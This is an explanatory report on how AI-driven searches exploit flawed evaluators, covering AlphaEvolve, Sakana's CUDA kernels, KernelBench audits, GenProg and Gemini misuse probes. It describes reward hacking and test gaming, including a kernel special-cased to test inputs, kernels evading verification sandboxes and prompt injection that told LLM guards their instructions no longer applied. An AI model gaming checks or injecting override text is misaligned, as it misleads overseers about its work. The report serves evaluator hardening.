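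A straight line between two points on an upward-bulging arc runs below the arc. For instance, a graph that joins half of all pairs of vertices can avoid triangles, but in one that joins two thirds of them, at least 22.2% of triples must form triangles. At 60% of pairs, the line between these points gives 13.3%, while the true minimum is about 14.2%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the straight lines cut off as much area as possible. The researchers noticed the mistake when AlphaEvolve's score beat the known optimum.

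The repaired evaluator used only what can be proved from each graph about other densities. Removing lines cannot create triangles, so a graph's triangle share is also achievable at any lower density. Adding lines raises the triangle share by at most three times the increase in density. In the example, these rules give a worst-case estimate of 22.2% at 60% of pairs. This is higher than the true value, but no placement of the points can push the estimate below the true value. The estimate improves with more points, and AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

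The researchers caught this exploit because they knew the answer. On an open problem, the same score could have looked like a discovery, so it is a good idea to test an evaluator on a solved problem first.

A surprising score can also reveal a mistake in people's reasoning. In a problem about polynomials posed by Marcel de Bruin and Ambikeshwar Sharma, AlphaEvolve could not find counterexamples to some inequalities the researchers expected to be false. They then realized they had overlooked the condition that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

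### A sofa that passes through walls

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions and rotations, and the evaluator computed the largest shape that could follow it.

If the evaluator checked the shape only at the listed positions, a candidate could list just two, one before the corner and one after it. A rectangle 1 unit wide and 10 units long would then score 10, because it fits into the first arm of the corridor and, after a quarter turn, into the second. The largest possible area for a shape that can get around the corner is about 2.2195. To move between the two positions, the rectangle would have to pass through a wall, which is called clipping in video games.

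The researchers anticipated this exploit. According to Tao, their evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times. They made each movement along the path very small. If no point moves more than 0.001 units between two checks, for example, any part that starts at least 0.001 units from every wall cannot cross one before the next check. The evaluator can discard any other part.

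With this score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. It also found a new shape for a three-dimensional version, in which the corridor turns twice. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the shape's volume at 1.84 and prove that it is at least 1.81. They estimate the two earlier designs at 1.74 and 1.77, so the new shape is probably larger even at its proven minimum. The worst-case score is slightly less accurate, but its errors can only lower a candidate's score.

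### Programs tested only on perfect squares

The sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. An easy arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, and the best uses 2,112. When *n* is a perfect square, the minimum for an *n* by *n* grid is *n* + 2√*n* − 3.

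Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that worked for every *n* but scored it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. Some constructed the right tiling directly, while others reached it without any clear principle. They show one program's results on other sizes, where it was optimal for some and not for others.

FunSearch's packing rules had a similar problem on unfamiliar data. The program met the evaluator's criteria but not everything specified in the prompt. This doesn't matter for the competition problem, because 2025 is a perfect square (45²) and people can check the tiling itself. Finding a program that works for all grids requires an evaluator that also tests other sizes, which the researchers suggest as a next experiment.

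Wider tests are of limited use when a question concerns sizes that no computer can reach. In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve seemed to beat a known growth rate of *N*^1.5 for sets of about 30,000 numbers. The researchers believe that the gain would disappear for much larger sets. The gain seems to depend on log log *N*, which is about 2.3 when *N* is 30,000 and only 5.4 when *N* has 100 digits. They concluded this by analyzing the construction, because tests on larger sets would have given much the same result.

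### A hidden function that the oracle gave away

In two further experiments, the evolved programs could question language models, and the answers affected the score. The first was a game of guessing hidden mathematical functions, which ranged from straight lines to very complicated combinations. A program earned 1,000 units for each function it identified and spent 1 unit to learn a function's value at one point. For 10 units, it could either ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function, or get help from another model that did not know it. The game ended after five wrong guesses.

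At first the programs worked as the researchers had hoped. They queried the oracle about general properties, such as whether the function repeated at regular intervals. They then passed the answers and some of the function's values to the other model, which wrote a custom search for the exact formula.

The evaluator used about a hundred functions, so a program could not do well by luck or by specializing in one type. Scoring one program therefore took hundreds of calls to language models, and the researchers could afford only very cheap ones. They had instructed the oracle never to reveal the whole function, but when a program worded its question in a certain way, the oracle sometimes repeated the formula in its answer. The search selected programs that exploited this, and the best ones then differed mainly in how quickly they got the formula out of the oracle.

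The researchers responded by restricting the oracle to "yes" or "no" and converting any other output to "yes", so the limit holds even if the oracle does not follow its instructions. A single answer can no longer contain a formula, and the penalty for 100 questions would equal the reward for a correct guess. However, the oracle often answered difficult questions incorrectly, and the other model did not always write working code. The evolved programs beat those without access to language models but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

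### A logic puzzle with gullible guards

The second experiment used a new puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions and then opens a door.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that wrote the questions in English, chose which guard to ask, and picked a door. Cheap language models played the guards, each with instructions describing its character and the prizes. The evaluator ran the program on all 36 arrangements of guards and doors and scored it by the average prize. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

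Within minutes of reaching that level, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should win $110 every time. It used the standard trick of asking a guard what it would say if asked a particular question. A liar then has to lie about the lie it would tell, which reveals the truth. But the cheap models often got confused by such questions, so the strategy earned only $83, a poor score for a correct solution.

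Later programs reworded the question, at first honestly. Georgiev and colleagues list a series of attempts, which amount to the following:

| How the program asked | Average prize |
|---|---|
| The logically correct question | $83 |
| The same question in clearer words | $93, then $94 |
| A plain request to confirm a fact, leaving out the logic | $96 |
| A request to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
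| A false report of a system fault that required a truthful answer | $103 |
| A false announcement that the guard's instructions no longer applied | $110 |

The last question does not solve the puzzle, because it asks directly about the prize behind Door B. If the guards kept to their rules, only the truthful one would answer correctly. A held-out test with guards simulated by ordinary code would have exposed this exploit and given the earlier, correct strategy its full $110, but the questions would have to be in a form that code can interpret.

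Language models can also be unreliable judges when nobody manipulates them. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) reports on a search with OpenEvolve in which a language model supplied part of the score. When the model scored the same program several times, its scores spanned the entire possible range. Giving these scores a low weight penalized bad programs too little, while a high weight let lucky scores interfere with the search.

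### What the system's notes show about intent

AlphaEvolve's language model writes notes along with its code, and these show how its approach to the puzzle changed. It first identified the guards' handling of the questions, not the logic, as the obstacle. In a later note, it proposed prompt injection, which is writing text that gets a language model to disregard its instructions. This was meant to "attack the framework of the simulation itself" instead of playing within the puzzle's rules.

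The note described the exploit correctly, and the manipulative questions followed it, which is good evidence that the manipulation did not arise only from random edits and selection. Georgiev and colleagues describe the episode in terms of intent, writing that AlphaEvolve "realized" what the problem was and tried to "trick" the guards.

The notes are weaker evidence of a wish to deceive the researchers. The model wrote out its plan openly, and the paper mentions no rule against manipulating the guards. The model may have treated the guards' confusion as a technical fault to work around. The notes also don't establish a lasting aim, because comments left in the code return to the model in later prompts, so an idea can persist even if the model keeps no memory of its own. The published notes are also a selection, and a plausible explanation may not describe what produced the code. Repeating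 the same step many times, with and without the earlier comments, would show how much those comments influenced the next question.

Individual lines can seem more significant than they are. The winning strategy did not always need its second question, so in most programs that question was trivial. In one, it read as a thank-you to the guard followed by "is this the end?", but a comment in the code marked it as an unused placeholder.

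Even this kind of evidence is missing for the geometric exploits. In search mode, a program may use an ordinary numerical method that moves points to improve the score. If the evaluator rewards points that nearly coincide, such a method can bring them together without any text that mentions cheating.

Someone reading the notes could still have noticed the exploit in the puzzle before it reached $110. But if the evaluator automatically penalized suspicious notes, the search would favor programs that manipulated the guards without mentioning it.

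## Evolving fast GPU code: when tests stand in for correctness

Georgiev and colleagues could examine a polygon or a sofa after the search ended, but a program for everyday use also has to work on inputs nobody has tried. Evaluators for such programs usually run some tests and accept whatever passes. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI relied on such an evaluator when it announced speedups of up to 100 times for common AI operations, and it had to correct the claim within days.

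### How a kernel gets its score

AI researchers rarely write their own GPU kernels, the programs that perform individual operations on a chip built to do many calculations at once. Instead, they use PyTorch, a software library with ready-made kernels for common operations. Few people have the skills to write faster kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its GPUs, so companies would like to automate the job.

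Sakana tested its system on KernelBench, a set of 250 operations written in PyTorch, which range from single steps to whole neural networks. The evaluator works roughly as follows:

1. Compile the candidate kernel.
2. Run the PyTorch version and the candidate on the same random inputs.
3. Reject the candidate if the two outputs differ by more than a small tolerance.
4. Time both, and divide PyTorch's time by the candidate's.

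A score of 2 means the candidate is twice as fast. Step 4 measures speed directly, apart from some timing noise, but step 3 checks correctness only on a sample of inputs.

Suppose the operation is to add up a list of numbers. A GPU program might split the list into blocks of 256 and add up the blocks in parallel. If the length is not a multiple of 256, some numbers are left over, and the program needs extra code for them. A candidate without that code behaves like this:

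| Length of list | Full blocks | Numbers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 256 | Right |
| 512 | 2 | 512 | Right |
| 1,024 | 4 | 1,024 | Right |
| 1,025 | 4 | 1,024 | Misses the last number |

An evaluator that tests only the first three lengths accepts this program and scores it higher than a correct one, because skipping the extra code makes it slightly faster.

More tests would catch this mistake, but they cannot cover every possible input. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 quintillion possible combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, and many kernels receive millions of numbers at once.

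### The AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes Sakana's system, in which a language model first translated each operation from PyTorch to CUDA and an evolutionary search then tried to make the translation faster. Each prompt included up to five working kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and a mix of models proposed four new ones at a time. The model calls cost about $15 per kernel.

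Sakana announced "speedups as high as 10—100x", as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), but most of the results were much more modest. The best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 operations, and the median speedup among those 186 was 1.52x. Over all 250, the median was 1.34x. The large speedups came from a few operations. Lange and colleagues named certain 3D convolutions and multiplication by a diagonal matrix as two kinds that had reached 50x or more.

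Sakana had published its kernels, so outsiders could run them. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to a reposted news story, Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. A Twitter user called main_horse helped establish that the search had found a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

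*KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common flaw of this type. The evaluator runs the PyTorch version first, so the right answer is already in the GPU's memory when the candidate starts. If the evaluator then looks for the candidate's output in that same memory, a kernel that does nothing can pass as both correct and extremely fast.

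In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana conceded that such a search "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The company said it had closed the loophole. The number of affected kernels is less clear, since the statement refers to "a number of cases" and the amended report to "a small percentage of cases".

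In September 2025, Sakana AI published a follow-up paper, Lange, Sun and colleagues' *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, and its announcement page now carries that paper's abstract instead of the original claims. The researchers ran a newer version of the system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks they considered flawed. These averages are for a different system, so they don't correct the median of 1.52 from February, which a few absurd speedups would hardly have changed anyway.

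The September paper gives two examples of "cheating" kernels, of the same two kinds that Sakana singled out in February. One multiplies by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. This only requires multiplying each row of the other matrix by a single number, but KernelBench's PyTorch version also multiplied by all the zeros. With 1,000 rows, that means 1,000 times as many multiplications. The evolved kernel skipped them and ran 51 times as fast. The comparison was at fault, and it seems unfair to call this cheating, since the kernel computes the right answer on every input.

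The other example ran 124 times as fast. Its task applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1, near the end. By mistake, the list has only one number, so the share is always 1 and the steps before softmax don't affect the output. The kernel's code still contains the loops for the whole convolution, but it never uses their result and writes out a constant. Testing more inputs would not have exposed this, because the constant is the right answer for all of them.

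The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 depends on which tasks count as flawed. The researchers excluded nearly 90 of the 200, most of them because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the PyTorch version inefficient. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had removed only 43 of the full 250 with its own filters. Lange and colleagues knew about METR's filtering in February but chose to use the tasks unchanged to keep their results comparable with KernelBench's.

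### What later benchmarks changed

The developers of KernelBench repaired many of the flawed tasks and added a wider choice of random inputs. They also recommend comparing every claimed speed with what the chip could possibly do. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 137 billion operations. An H100, one of Nvidia's GPUs, can do at most about 990 trillion per second in the number format they use, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel reports less, something is almost certainly wrong. (A method like Strassen's, which needs fewer multiplications, could in principle beat this limit honestly.)

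*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel problems, builds such a limit into the score:

*S* = (*T*_b − *T*_min) / ((*T*_k − *T*_min) + (*T*_b − *T*_min))

Here *T*_k is the candidate's time, *T*_b the time of a good existing kernel, and *T*_min the estimated limit. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the existing kernel takes 100, a candidate that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A time below the limit prompts an investigation, which may also show that the estimate was wrong.

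The benchmark's developers saw three kinds of exploit. Some kernels did their work where the timer did not measure it. Others computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned a stored copy during the timed runs. A third group tampered with the timer or calculated with less precision than the task required. The repaired evaluator moves the data to a new address before each run and checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. It also forbids one way of running work in parallel, even though legitimate kernels sometimes use it. Before release, the developers had an AI agent search every problem for loopholes and dropped the problems it could exploit.

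Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, measured how much of the reported speedup remains under stricter checks. They tested seven language models in May 2026, giving each five independent attempts per problem and no feedback. Under the usual rules, the kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Under the stricter rules, they were only 0.88 times as fast.

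Most of this drop comes from a faster PyTorch baseline, not from catching wrong answers. Newer GPUs have a setting that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and KernelBench had timed PyTorch with the setting off. A kernel could therefore get credit for using the faster circuits, though any PyTorch user can get the same gain by changing one line. On the 97 usable problems that chain several steps together, turning the setting on for PyTorch lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and stricter tests then lowered it only to 0.85. The tests mattered more on single-step problems, where they alone reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17.

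The stricter tests repeat each check with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. In 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one model had a kernel that passed the old test and failed a new one. Some of these failures were exploits, and others were ordinary numerical mistakes, such as a variance formula that loses accuracy when the inputs are large.

The clearest example concerns ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. KernelBench's test inputs all lay between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the size used in the test, and ran a proper ReLU kernel otherwise. It scored a speedup of 374 and would also have passed tests with new sizes. The error appeared only when inputs of the original size included negative numbers.

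Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate, and the evidence is better than in most such cases. The model's prompt included the code for generating the test inputs. The model wrote the program in a single attempt, so no evolutionary search had selected it from thousands of variants.

After both repairs, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models read the code of each, and both flagged the same six. The researchers checked those six by hand and found four real exploits, or 0.9% of the 453. They don't describe a manual check of kernels that only one model flagged, so the true number could be higher. The four exploits disappeared when the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompt and generated new kernels.

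These results don't show what a long search with current models could achieve. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on the multi-step problems in a lower-precision number format, where PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default. Researchers also still disagree about what makes a fair comparison. The PyTorch version of one smooth function, GELU, runs seven kernels in a row, and GPT-5.5 merged them into one that was 8.5 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues present this as a genuine improvement, but Sakana's September paper lists the same task as flawed because the PyTorch version is inefficient.

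Other audits suggest that weak tests are common. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a language model look for flaws in kernels for KernelBench's single-step tasks and write a test for each suspected flaw. Zhang and colleagues report that this showed the original tests overestimated correctness by 31%. Outside kernels, in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that current models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) given only the task description.

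### AlphaEvolve on encryption code

A wrong answer matters more in encryption than on a benchmark. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but it is very slow. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes how Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up three of its basic operations on TPUs, with 100 chips running for up to a day. One operation became 2.5 times as fast, and the other two became 31% and 18% faster.

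The score was the running time on real chips, and a candidate had to pass several checks before it counted:

- For one encryption scheme, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the result and compared it with the right answer.
- For the other scheme, it used a hidden set of encrypted inputs with known outputs.
- If a search could change the settings of the encryption, a standard tool estimated whether breaking it would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps.
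- A programmer reviewed the winning program before it went into the software library.

In the first version of these tests, the evaluator did not test every entry in a lookup table used by one operation. The table has three yes-or-no inputs, which give only eight combinations, so the researchers changed the evaluator to test them all. The encrypted data has far too many possible values to test this way.

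The largest single gain came when AlphaEvolve removed a conversion between number formats, which is safe only if the numbers lie between 0 and 255. Like the ReLU exploit, this shortcut relies on a limited range of inputs. The mathematics of the encryption scheme guarantees that range, so the shortcut works on all valid data, whereas the inputs in the ReLU test only happened to fall within a limited range. Comparing outputs on test data can't reveal this difference, so someone has to know where the numbers come from.

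Comparing outputs also cannot reveal whether a program leaks secrets through its running time. The researchers mention such leaks as a danger of AI-written encryption code, and they started with homomorphic encryption because the data the program handles is already encrypted. They would like to replace the human review with an automatic proof that the old and new programs always produce the same output, but they call this an unsolved research problem.

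### GenProg's patches

Search programs were exploiting weak tests long before language models could write code. GenProg, a system for repairing software automatically, made random changes to a faulty program and kept the versions that passed more tests. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in widely used software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, ran the published patches again and compared the outputs with the right ones:

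| | Patches | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as successful | 414 | 55 |
| Really pass the tests used in the search | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

About three quarters of the reported patches failed their own tests. Of the 110 that passed, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program.

The failures in the first group went unnoticed because the evaluator did not check the output. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported a normal exit. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and the evaluator ran it with the patched version. If a patch broke PHP badly enough to crash the script, the evaluator counted a pass. As with the memory flaw in kernel benchmarks, the candidate could affect the process that evaluated it.

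The deletions show a different weakness, which is gaps in test coverage. Typically, only the test that triggered the defect used the affected feature, so removing the feature made every test pass. One patch deleted a faulty safety check in libtiff, reopening a hole that could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. Human programmers had worked with the same tests without removing needed features, because they knew what the software was for.

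Better tests ruled out bad patches but did not lead GenProg to good ones. When Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts and added tests that exposed the wrong patches, GenProg found 13 new patches, all wrong. With two more tests, it found none. This was partly because its possible edits rarely included a correct repair. The score also gave little guidance, since most of the faulty programs already passed all tests but one, leaving no intermediate scores to indicate progress towards a repair.

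Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali's patches passed the tests for 27 defects and were correct for three, while GenProg's passed for 18 and were correct for two. Removing functionality was therefore the right repair for three defects, including both that GenProg repaired correctly.

### Catching exploits in code that people cannot read

An implausible speed is the easiest sign of an exploit to notice, even when the code is unreadable. The search makes this sign more obvious, because it favors the highest score and tends to push an exploit to an extreme like 374. But checking for implausible speeds can miss small exploits, such as the adding program that drops leftover numbers, which would be only slightly faster than a correct one. Even if the evaluator automatically rejects every time below the hardware limit, the search can still keep exploits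 with times just above it. The check also doesn't apply to GenProg's patches, which had no speed to examine.

Testing on new inputs can also catch incorrect code without anyone reading it, provided the testers vary the right property of the inputs. Different sizes would expose the adding program but not the ReLU kernel, and negative numbers would do the reverse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to anticipate their four fixed variations.

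Reading the code showed that GenProg's patches were deletions and that the convolution kernel wrote out a constant. This check is the most likely to fail as programs become harder to follow. Some submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* already contained ready-made machine code, disguised as text, which bypassed any review of the source. Language models can read more code than people can, but they make mistakes. For its September paper, Sakana tuned language-model reviewers on 30 kernels each, and they classified between 73% and 82% of kernels correctly. Suppose a search produces 100 exploits and a reviewer catches 80. The other 20 stay in the program database, and if they have the highest scores, the search builds on them.

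Checks inside a program can make up for some of this if the people who set up the search decide what the model may change. Google's matrix multiplication kernel stayed correct because AlphaEvolve could choose only the tile sizes. AlphaEvolve wrote code freely for Google's attention kernel, so experts had to confirm that the final version was correct for all inputs. If nobody understands the code well enough to do that, more tests can make an error less likely, but only a proof can rule it out.

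## Evolving detectors of misuse: scores measured on limited data

Nobody can prove that a detector of harmful requests is right about every input, because harmful requests have no exact definition. People can only measure how often the detector errs on labeled examples, and luck affects the result. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported using AlphaEvolve to design such detectors for the company's language model, Gemini. The search found better designs, but part of the apparent improvement was probably luck.

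### Reading Gemini's activations

A language model converts each token (a word or part of one) in its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from the activations and flags the request if the score exceeds a threshold. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model judge the request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses.

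AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, which gives each token a value *v* and a weight *w* and computes a weighted average:

output = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

The attention probe adds up several weighted averages over a text's tokens, and a short attack in a long text may barely change them. Suppose one suspicious token has weight 100 and every other token has weight 1. The suspicious token has about half of the total weight in a request of 100 tokens, but only 0.01% in a request of a million. The probe missed 88% of attacks in long inputs. Training it on long inputs largely solved this but cost 22 times as much.

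Each candidate was a design for a probe. The evaluator trained it on short requests, measured several error rates on other data, and multiplied each by a weight:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 200 |
| False alarms on long inputs | 40 |
| False alarms on cybersecurity requests | 6.7 |
| Missed attacks in short requests | 4 |
| Missed attacks in long inputs | 4 |

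AlphaEvolve tried to reduce the score, which was the largest of the five weighted results. The weights made a false alarm on one ordinary request in 1,000 count as much as missing one attack in 20. These weights come from the paper's appendix. According to the main text, however, the score left out false alarms on long inputs.

### What 2,500 designs achieved

AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs in one large run. Early on, it replaced the average with a maximum, so that harmless text could no longer dilute a suspicious token. The researchers had developed the same idea but had not included it in the starting program. The final design also used the lowest value in the text, along with learned gates that adjust each token's values.

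Late in the run, the best programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts had asked the model for a "crazy idea" that nobody else would think of. The final program uses ordinary operations, so the comments described the code poorly.

Kramár and colleagues then retrained the designs on their final training data and tested them:

| Detector | Overall test error | Missed attacks in long inputs | Missed known jailbreaks | False alarms on long inputs |
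|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (start) | 3.53% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEvolve, early | 2.87% | 7.79% | 42.28% | 1.11% |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 2.53% | 4.76% | 11.28% | 1.72% |
| Researchers' chosen design | 2.64% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 2.04% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 0.7% |

The overall error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. AlphaEvolve reduced it by 28%. In a statistical simulation of repeated training, its final design beat the attention probe more than 96% of the time, but it was no better than the design the researchers chose, which averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

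Jailbreaks are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. The search did not score designs on jailbreaks, and the final design missed more than four times as many as the starting probe. The overall gain also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. When Kramár and colleagues gave these a fifth of the weight, the attention probe's error was 0.94% and AlphaEvolve's was 0.96%.

Performance improved less on test data than on the search's own metric. The researchers believe that a large early drop in that metric came from "climbing randomness", since the same design can do better or worse depending on the random numbers that start its training. They reduced this noise by training each candidate several times. Small samples also add noise. The study lists only 202 long harmless inputs for validation, and if the search used those, one extra false alarm would have counted as much as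 missing 5% of attacks.

Factors other than luck could also explain the gap. The final test used different weights, and the researchers deliberately drew its data from different sources. The test was also not entirely independent of the search, which had used some long inputs to choose among designs. Kramár and colleagues say their probes matched one trained on long inputs while using only short ones, but the AlphaEvolve probes were selected partly on long inputs, even though they were trained only on short ones. They note that the evolved designs also did well on 12 unrelated tasks with another model. However, the plain attention probe did equally well on those tasks, which did not require generalizing from short to long inputs.

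The researchers recommend such searches for safety problems that people can express as one or a few numbers. They advise starting with a small run, comparing the score with measurements that the search doesn't optimize, and fixing the evaluator before a larger run. They warn that this preparation takes a lot of work. Their own design performed as well as the search's, so the benefit here seems modest. To decide whether reducing noise in the scores was worthwhile, they simulated a simplified search in which each program had a random improvement and a random measurement error.

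### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a candidate's score is *m* = *g* + *e*, where *g* is its true quality and *e* is the measurement error, and both follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score among 1,000 candidates is about 4.6.

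Quality and error have the same distribution here, so on average each accounts for half of a score. The winner's expected quality is therefore only about 2.3. Errors average zero across all candidates, but winners' errors tend to be positive because an error that raises a candidate's score helps it win.

In general, if quality has variance σ_g² and error has variance σ_e², the best of *N* candidates has these expected values, measured from the average candidate:

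score = κ_N √(σ_g² + σ_e²)

quality = κ_N σ_g² / √(σ_g² + σ_e²)

Here κ_N is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for decisions in general. In its example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, but the one that looks best has an expected score of 0.85.

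Choosing the highest score still helps in this model, since a winner worth 2.3 is far better than an average candidate. But a search that spends everything on trying more candidates can do worse while seeming to do better. With quality and single-measurement error both of variance 1, 10,000 measurements give these results:

| Measurements | Winner's score | Winner's quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each of 10,000 candidates | 5.4 | 2.7 |
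| 10 for each of 1,000 candidates | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 100 for each of 100 candidates | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Real searches build on earlier winners and usually reuse the same data. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much this inflates scores. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Judged against 600 questions that the loop never saw, its score after about 20 rounds was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with a fixed set of 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

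For improvements accepted in the first round, before any reuse, Hu and Tang's version of the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions. The measured average was 9.1, though individual tasks differed from the prediction by several points. Hu and Tang evolved instructions rather than programs, so overstatements in AlphaEvolve may differ in size.

### Goodhart's law and rare large errors

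The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors, as in the calculation above.
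- Extremal: very high scores come from unusual candidates, for which the score no longer tracks the goal. Estimating an integral from sample points works for smooth functions, for example, but AlphaEvolve found highly irregular ones.
- Causal: someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of selecting longer answers because good answers tend to be long.
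- Adversarial: someone with different aims works against the measure. Attackers can reword their requests to get past a probe, so its error rate on old attacks may be too optimistic.

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that a bug adds 10 points to the score of one candidate in 1,000, whatever its quality. A search of 100 candidates will probably not include an affected candidate, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.6. A search of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, which will almost certainly win. With this larger search, the winner's expected quality falls to about 1.0, although its expected score rises to about 8.

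*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result for scores whose errors are independent of quality. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, the expected quality of what passes falls back to the average for all candidates as the required score rises without limit. If large errors become rare fast enough, as they do in a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising.

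Selecting the candidates with the highest scores can even lower quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that with some distributions of error, quality falls as the score rises among the top candidates. They estimate that in such cases, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even if score and quality have a correlation of 0.99. AlphaEvolve's final probe was the best of about 2,500, or the top 0.04%. Whether this result applies to the probe depends on how common large errors were in its evaluator, which Kramár and colleagues do not report.

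Errors may also depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study normal distributions in which quality has variance *a*, error has variance *b*, and the two have covariance *c*. For very high scores, each extra point of score then brings about this much quality:

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the fraction is one half, as before. If quality varies more than error, it is always positive. But with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −0.25, so a higher score means lower quality. This can happen when candidates earn undeserved points by giving up something useful, as GenProg's patches did when they deleted parts of a program to pass its tests.

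### Remedies and their costs

Larger samples reduce random error, but a fixed budget then covers fewer candidates. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, one of the systems in the Berkeley studies, with a limit of 1,000 evaluations. With 256 questions, GEPA found only three candidates, and its real gains were no larger than with 16, though its reported gains were far more accurate. In Hu and Tang's own loops, using 256 questions instead of 16 raised one model's real gain at classifying questions from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but did not clearly help on mathematics.

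People can also correct the score by calculation alone. In the example with 1,000 candidates, halving every score gives the right expected quality but leaves the ranking unchanged. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a case in which a correction would change the choice. If quality has variance 1 and the error is always either +10 or −10, a score of 10.5 almost certainly means a quality of 0.5, while a score of −8 means a quality of 2. This correction requires knowing how the errors are distributed, and an extremal search can reach candidates whose error distribution nobody knows.

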